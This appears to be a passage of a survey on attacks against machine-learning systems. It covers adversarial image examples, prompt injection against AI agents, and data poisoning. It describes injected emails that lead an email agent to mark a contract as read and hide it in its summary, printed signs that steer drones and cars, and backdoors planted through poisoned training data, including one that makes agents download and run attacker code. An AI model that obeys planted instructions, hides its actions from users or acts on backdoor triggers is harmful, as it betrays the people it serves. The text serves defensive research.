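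The same idea could explain transfer. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original classifier. That is the expected result if perturbations transfer when two networks rely on the same fragile features.

### Plain defects, and what the experiment left open

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in August 2019, Goh (2019) checked whether the perturbations might also carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-target data, well above guessing, but 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target data, which is below guessing. The 63.3% result therefore overstates what fragile features can do on their own, while the 43.7% result is more reliable.

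Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without adversarial perturbations. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs got 49.7% of the ordinary test set right. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, making this a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those labelled pictures classified handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy.

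In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answer that they had this kind of distillation in mind, because a new model can only learn to classify well if the features passed on to it are good ones. Passing on a quirk would not help it classify ordinary photographs.

The strongest challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way, still answer correctly. These perturbations fooled the target network on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But they caused the same wrong answer in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, the new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 23.7% with PGD. So there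 are some adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about the data.

Even Nakkiran's PGD result was weaker than the original 43.7%. His new classifier matched the shifted labels, which follow the visible shapes, on 40.4% of test photographs. Engstrom and colleagues report that in their version the fragile features had more influence than the robust ones. The relative influence of the two kinds of feature seems to depend on the details of the attack.

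Nakkiran also constructed a case in which the vulnerability comes from how the network is trained, not from the images. Each image is all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values are about -1 or +1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images. It was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. To fit the mislabelled images, the network had to make its answer change sharply over short distances.

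Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some would remain even if the defects were removed. I think this narrower claim has held up. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds and calls the ones that don't use features of the data "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

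It remains unclear what the fragile features are. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that the definition of these features is flawed, because a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one also counts as useful and non-robust. Such mixtures can't explain the result of the fixed-target experiment, because the perturbation would flip only the useless part and the new classifier would learn the wrong labels.

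*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of usefulness. If fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone. The paper concludes that fragile features fail this test.

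### What robustness costs in accuracy

If classifiers get some of their accuracy from fragile features, giving up those features should make them less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this must happen in a simple invented task.

Each input in the task has a label y of +1 or -1 and two kinds of features. One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and -y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η × y and variance 1. In an example with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the same sign as y only about 51% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting y on its own.

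A classifier that uses the sign of their average is right about 99.9% of the time. The average has mean 0.03 × y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move each weak feature towards the wrong label, which changes the mean of the average from 0.03 × y to -0.03 × y. The classifier is then right only when the average falls at least three standard deviations from its new mean, towards the correct label, which happens about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or -1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

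This trade-off applies to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if accuracy on unaltered inputs is 1 - δ, accuracy under this attack is at most 19 × δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can thus have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The strong feature disagrees with the weak ones on about 5% of unaltered inputs, where the weak ones are right, and on about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong one is right. The factor of 19 is the ratio of those two rates. The attacked weak features are identical to genuine ones from the other category, so a classifier can't detect which situation it is in and has to rely on one kind of feature or the other.

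More data would not help, because the task itself creates the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images could improve clean accuracy when training examples were few, especially for handwritten digits. With larger training sets, it reduced clean accuracy.

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* measures the loss of clean accuracy for the 186 robust models in the RobustBench rankings. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

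| Test | Robust models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against an ordinary model of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much performance is lost by making a model robust. The best ordinary models are often larger or more modern, which accounts for part of the difference in the third column. But exact design matches were available for only 90 of the 186 models, and even matched models can differ in training data. Some robust models had a great deal of extra data, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is.

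The loss is smaller for the most robust models. The top ten in the first row are on average 5.9 points below the best ordinary model, about half the average gap for all 98. *VanillaBench* also lists two robust models that beat their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on ImageNet. If only exact matches count, the ImageNet case alone remains. Its margin is small, and for many standard designs the comparison uses the original training recipe although a better one exists.

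There are better theoretical reasons to think that robustness need not reduce accuracy, at least in some tasks. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task very similar to their own model in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. Gilmer's spheres and Nakkiran's squares also have robust solutions that ordinary training can miss. It is not known whether photographs resemble these tasks or the one with 10,000 weak features. People recognise objects robustly, which suggests that much better classifiers are possible. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

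Ilyas is less worried about the loss, which he told *Communications of the ACM* is "not necessarily a bad thing". If the aim is to recognise images the way people do, the lower figure is probably more realistic.

### How many images a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a category, such as "cat", as the set of all images that the network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence, including images that would never come from a camera. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", and stop when that confidence passes 90%.

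They then estimate how many dimensions the samples span. One of their measures, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, ... of the samples along independent directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

If all the variation lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is spread equally over 50 directions, the ratio is 50.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. On this measure, the set of images that a standard network with 0% robust accuracy assigns to a category spans about 3,060 dimensions. The natural images of a category span about 10, or about 20 on a second measure based on distances between neighbouring samples. On ImageNet, a standard network's sets span more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP's sets are about as large, even when a string of random letters replaces the description of the image.

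A large number of dimensions matters because it brings the set closer to everything else. In a room, a random point is usually nearer to a sheet stretched from wall to wall than to a wire, since the sheet leaves only one direction in which the point can be away from it. For a simplified set shaped like a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues derive an approximate squared distance from a random point:

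(D - d)/6 + [ max(0, √(d/6) - R) ]²

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term grows with the number of directions the ellipsoid doesn't extend into. In a space of D = 3,072 dimensions, it is about 509 for an ellipsoid of dimension d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. The second term depends on how far the ellipsoid extends in its own d directions. In the simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

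This predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move an input a squared distance of at most about 3, so even the closest simulated ellipsoids would be out of reach, but the sets in real networks can be much closer.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with widely varying robust accuracy. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and these sets were farther from random starting images. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Even the most robust networks had sets of about 250 dimensions, far more than natural images have. Most samples looked like noise to a person, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from sets with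 unusually few dimensions.

The result is a correlation across networks that differ in many other ways. Adversarial training might shrink the sets as a side effect of making networks robust, and no experiment in the study tested the effect of reducing the dimension directly.

The sampling method may also account for part of the correlation. The samples start as random noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 dimensions. If a fragile network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, the samples are still mostly noise and will also span nearly all the dimensions. A robust network needs larger changes, which can make the samples more alike. The measured dimension would then partly reflect how easy the network is to fool, which is what it is supposed to explain.

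The 90% threshold is also a problem, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, while standard ones often exceed 95%. The threshold therefore requires confidence that is unusually high for a robust network but fairly ordinary for a standard one. The researchers also left out networks that mask their gradients, because sampling them would have taken much more computing time.

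### Predictions that would separate the explanations

If adversarial examples are mainly defects of training, more data, cleaner labels and earlier stopping should make ordinary networks robust. If they come from useful but fragile features, ordinary training should keep producing vulnerable networks as long as those features improve accuracy. Undefended CLIP fails completely under attack despite its very large training set, which is evidence against a simple shortage of data as the cause. Training could still have defects that more data of the same kind would not fix.

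The accounts also differ on whether making a network robust must reduce its accuracy. If adversarial examples come from a defect, fixing it should not reduce accuracy, so the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks of the same design should close as training improves. Under the features account, part of the gap should remain even with unlimited data, unless robust features can supply the same information as non-robust ones. A proper test would train both kinds of network on the same growing collection of images. *VanillaBench* can't do this because it uses published models.

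The decisive experiment would be to reduce the number of dimensions of the perceptual manifold without using attacks in training. If robust accuracy then rose, and stayed up under adaptive attacks, the number of dimensions would be a plausible cause of adversarial examples. If the network remained easy to fool, the number of dimensions would only be a by-product.

A test that needs less computation could use the rebuilt images from Ilyas and colleagues. Ordinary training on those images already gives a fairly robust network, so researchers could measure how many dimensions its sets span, preferably with samples that don't all start from noise. A large drop in that number would suggest that fragile features and oversized sets are two descriptions of the same problem, while little or no drop would mean that a network can become more robust without shrinking its sets.

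## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

The attacks on image classifiers relied on thousands of small numerical changes, but an attacker can mislead a language model with an ordinary sentence. In prompt injection, the attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The material can be an email, a web page, a comment in a computer program or a printed sign in front of a camera.

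### Why the boundary is weak

Most software can keep commands and data apart. A library catalogue, for example, can pass the title a visitor types to the database separately from the search command, so the database won't run the title as a command, whatever words it contains. A language model has only one input channel, so the surrounding software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page the agent has just opened and the model's own earlier output into one sequence of tokens.

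Developers put labels in this sequence to mark where each part came from, and they train the model to give some sources more authority than others. The model should use text from a web page as information but not follow instructions in it. Nothing in the program enforces this, so how well the labels work depends entirely on how well the training worked.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the consequences in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in 2023, when companies had just begun connecting language models to the web. An attacker could plant text on a web page, and the model would read it when it retrieved the page, so the attacker didn't need access to anyone's conversation. The systems they attacked included Microsoft's Bing chatbot. This differs from a user talking a model out of its rules, which is an attack on the developer's restrictions rather than on another user's task.

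In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how well models keep track of the labels. They trained a simple classifier to identify a text's label from a model's internal activations. They trained it on the same neutral text under every label, so it could learn only how the labels themselves affected the activations.

They then tried the classifier on a short conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. With the correct labels, it gave those passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning. The average was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The style of the text had much the same effect inside the model as the label, and it had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

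This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. Ye and colleagues think that today's models resist attacks mainly by recognising ones similar to those in their training, which would explain why new attacks keep succeeding.

### From a poisoned email to a normal reply

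An example from Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, shows how little the user may notice:

1. A user asks an email assistant to check the inbox for anything urgent.
2. The assistant's software fetches the emails and adds them to the model's input. One concerns a contract with a deadline. Another looks like marketing but contains a passage meant for the assistant.
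3. The model outputs a command to mark the contract email as read, and the software carries it out.
4. The model writes a summary of the inbox that leaves out the contract.

The user sees a normal reply and misses the deadline. The log of commands would show the change, but few people read such logs. The attacker didn't have to break into anything, because the user had already given the assistant permission to manage the inbox. Marking emails as read is also routine, so a filter that looks for unusual commands would probably let the command through.

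### A public competition

This email task was one of 41 scenarios in a competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, with several AI developers and the British and US government AI institutes. The agents in these scenarios used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. According to Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

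The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met set criteria, which always included hiding what had happened. Agents therefore took harmful actions more often than these figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in about half of those. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

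No model resisted every attack. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The threat model favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, they knew which command to trigger, and they could try repeatedly. The organisers had also asked for the developers' extra filters to be switched off. A real attacker usually has to guess what the user has asked for and which tools the agent has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

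That is reasonable for the attackers' knowledge, but less so for their skill. The rates average over every attempt, including beginners' first tries, and a few people had a large influence on the results. One participant submitted all 63 attacks in a group of near-identical texts that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An expert with the same access could well do better than the average.

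The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models to measure how often they transferred. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who has found a way past the strongest model can therefore expect to get past many weaker ones, although 44 attacks are a small sample. Attacks also often failed when repeated on the model they had beaten, so one trial per attack gives a noisy result.

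Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, and a three-week public contest against the agent software used in real products.

### The developers' own figures

In July 2026, Anthropic used a Gray Swan benchmark to compare its models with its competitors'. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

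| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The comparison comes from the company whose models did best in it, though an outside firm designed the test. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that an agent processed.

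Less evidence is available for newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no number.

A single model's results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. According to VentureBeat, its successor Opus 4.8 did worse in coding, where 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with added safeguards. The newer model may have done worse only because it faced a stronger attacker.

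The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out an attack that Anthropic's testers didn't think of. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adapted their attacks to each defence. Those attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of agent type and defence.

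### Signs that misdirect drones and cars

Some experimental robots use a model that processes both images and text to decide what to do next, so any writing in front of the camera becomes part of the model's input. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which the model reads the attacker's sign correctly and then acts on it, whereas the stop-sign stickers described earlier made a classifier misidentify the sign.

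Their attacker can't touch the robot or its software but can put a sign where the camera will capture it. The attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can try images on the model beforehand, but has no access to its internals. Simple handmade signs often failed, so the researchers used an automated search to find signs that worked across many views of a scene.

They tested three tasks. One drone had to choose an empty roof for an emergency landing instead of a crowded one, another had to find a particular police car, and a driving system had to choose a manoeuvre, for example at a crossing with pedestrians on it. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on images the search had not used.

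| Task | GPT-4o, without / with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, without / with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% / 71.4% | 21.9% / 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% / 91.0% | 15.0% / 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% / 81.9% | 33.1% / 51.3% |

The figures without a sign matter because InternVL2.5, a small open model, often made the dangerous choice even without one. In the driving task, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better ability to read text.

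They also printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with one beside it. In one case, its written explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model had evidently detected the danger, so better object recognition alone would not have fixed the problem.

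These experiments don't show that anyone can steer a commercial car this way. The driving system was a research design, both models are now old, and a production vehicle would probably have a separate braking system that doesn't use written advice.

### Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

A more capable model might be better at recognizing that it shouldn't follow instructions in a marketing email, but it may also be better at finding and following instructions, including an attacker's. The evidence so far supports both possibilities.

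Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate in the competition with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack (correlation -0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

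Within a single company's range, more capable models appear to resist attacks better. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. In the transfer test, 45% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which hid instructions in technical documents, found attack success rates of 84% to 90% for three small open models, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

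Newer and larger models usually also get newer safety training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. The relation between capability and robustness also varies between tests of the three GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic reports that attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark the order was reversed, and Sol was the most robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, and this seems the best reading of the evidence so far.

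The cleanest tests of whether longer reasoning helps against these attacks compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Dziemian and colleagues found that 30% of transferred attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. According to CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a community blog post relaying Anthropic's results, reasoning lowered the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks from 0.7% to 0.3%. With 200 attempts, the rate fell from 17.5% to 10.0%.

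These gains are modest, and reasoning doesn't guarantee safety. Ye and colleagues tested several reasoning models that nearly always resisted a standard injection, but a stronger attack made them leak a file in 56% to 70% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoning switched on when it came last in the competition. Most of its competitors ran without it, so the result is stronger evidence about Gemini than about reasoning.

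### Training the model or limiting the agent

Developers can train a model on examples of injected text so that it learns to carry on with the user's task. This works with any tool and leaves the agent free to do whatever the user needs. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that training can get attack success rates quite low, but it can't guarantee that the next attack will fail. Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist injection, yet in the competition it belonged to a group of open models that were generally easier to hijack than Claude and GPT.

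Training can also make an agent less useful, because users want it to follow some of the instructions in documents. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program by following its manual. A model that ignores all instructions in files can't do this, but if it follows any that look reasonable, an attacker can disguise malicious instructions as reasonable ones. An attack success rate doesn't measure lost usefulness, so a developer would also have to test how often the hardened model fails at legitimate tasks.

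Many products add further defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input and uses a detection tool called Prompt Shields. These defences make attacks harder, but they still depend on a learned system recognising an attack.

The alternative is to assume that injected text will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what the agent can do when that happens. The simplest measure is to withhold permissions. An assistant that can read emails but not change them can't be tricked into marking a contract as read. It is also less capable, because it can't tidy the inbox.

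CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tries to keep more of the agent's abilities. For the email task, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model receives the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the unread emails, has each one checked for urgency and displays the urgent ones.
2. A second model reads the emails and returns the information the program asks for. It has no tools, so it can't change anything.
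3. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before any action with consequences, it checks fixed rules, such as one against sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted email.

The poisoned email can't get the contract marked as read because the program has no such step, and the model that wrote the program never processed the email. This protection works even if neither model recognises the attack, but somebody has to write correct rules for each tool.

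Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It has particular difficulty with tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, no program written before reading the email can list the right steps. The software can ask the user to approve each step, but people who have to approve many harmless steps may stop checking them.

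CaMeL also protects actions better than it protects the content of an answer. If the second model reads several emails at once, a passage in one could still lead it to report that nothing is urgent, and the user could miss a deadline even though no forbidden action took place.

Limiting actions is harder still for a robot. A car must be able to stop and to drive on, and which it should do depends on what its camera shows, including genuine road signs. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that Burbano and colleagues suggest filters that check any text in an image before the system responds to it, and ways to authenticate written instructions. Authentication would be practical for a drone that takes orders from a single operator, but on public roads every legitimate sign would need something a car can verify.

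## Tampering with the data a system learns from

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. This changes the model itself, unlike adversarial images and injected instructions.

Spam filters that learn from their users are easy to tamper with. When users mark a message as spam, the filter treats its words as signs of spam in later messages. A spammer can therefore send junk full of ordinary office words and let the recipients report it. Suppose a filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages, 1% of which contain the word "meeting", while 10% of legitimate messages do. The word's naive Bayes weight is ln(0.01 / 0.10) = -2.3, which counts towards a message being legitimate. If users then report 2,500 junk messages that all contain the word, it appears in 2,600 of 12,500 spam messages, or 20.8%. Its weight becomes ln(0.208 / 0.10) = +0.7,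 which counts towards a message being spam. Once the spammer has done this to enough words, the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that its owner may switch it off.

### General damage, targeted errors and backdoors

This spammer wants to do general damage. An attacker who wants a targeted error could instead fill the junk with one company's name and products, so that the filter blocks mainly that company's mail. To plant a backdoor, the attacker could send many harmless messages containing a made-up word, so that the filter counts the word as a sign of legitimate mail. The filter then works normally until the attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the word to an advertisement.

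General damage depends on how much of the data is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a corrupted share ε and compared them with clean models of the same design. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, and found that the relative increase followed a power law:

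Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If damage grows as ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, a simple argument predicts a = 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a shift in the parameters proportional to ε raises the loss in proportion to ε². Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show that such exponents can arise when rare examples carry much of the information in the data. Because this kind of damage depends on the poisoned share, an attacker needs more poison to do the same damage with a larger training set.

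In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first clear backdoor in a neural network. They considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, as many did because training was expensive. The malicious trainer returns a network that performs as well as the best ones on the user's test images but misbehaves on inputs the trainer has chosen. Gu et al. built such networks to recognize handwritten digits and US street signs.

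A network can easily learn a backdoor of this kind. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label. The mark reliably predicts that label, so using it lowers the loss. Ordinary images don't contain the mark, so the network can learn the rule without losing accuracy on them.

### Why data from the web is exposed

If a developer collects training data from strangers, an attacker can tamper with the system without doing the training. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get chosen content into large public datasets and examines 10 such datasets.

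One attack works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Some addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later users of the list download. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. Another attack targets sites such as Wikipedia, which developers copy at predictable times. An edit made just before the copy stays in the dataset even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later.

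Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. A dataset's publisher can record a digital fingerprint of each file, so that the downloading program rejects files that have changed. The publisher can also randomise the copying times or give moderators time to review changes before copying. These remedies don't help against text that somebody posts openly and leaves online. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

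### The 250-document result

Until 2025, most poisoning experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, often 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

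The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing time efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

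The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, although the larger ones had processed far more clean text by then.

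Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. With n training examples, of which β were poisoned, this formula fitted the attack success rate closely:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(-0.86^β)

According to the formula, an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they change little with the size of the dataset.

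If an attacker needed to supply 0.1% of the training text, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents of the length used here, and larger training sets would require more. If the number of documents needed is constant, enlarging the training set doesn't make the attack harder. Larger training sets also draw on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to publish.

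The number of documents may be a smaller obstacle for attackers, though, than getting any text into the training data. Anthropic points out that attackers mostly struggle with this, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

### Getting past the filters

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted as a public comment would reach a training set. The researchers used saved web pages and posted nothing on real sites.

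1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%.
2. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones and ran a standard program for extracting text from pages. The poison survived in 71.9% of cases.
3. They applied the rules and classifiers that the developers of an open model use to select good English text. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed.

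Multiplying the three gives 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who chose only pages with one would need to post on about 6,300. The real number is probably higher, because some sites require a login or remove automated posts. It may also vary between developers, who may filter their data differently.

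Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. A filter that looks for strange text is therefore of limited use against an attacker who writes normal prose.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

Gibberish is a convenient test because researchers can measure it as soon as the first stage of training ends. But it is a very simple behaviour, and a developer would train the model further before releasing it. Souly and colleagues simulated this further training with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Training on German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced it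 to below 30%.

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* a more harmful backdoor that survived later training on clean data. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer.

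They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare characters |
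|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

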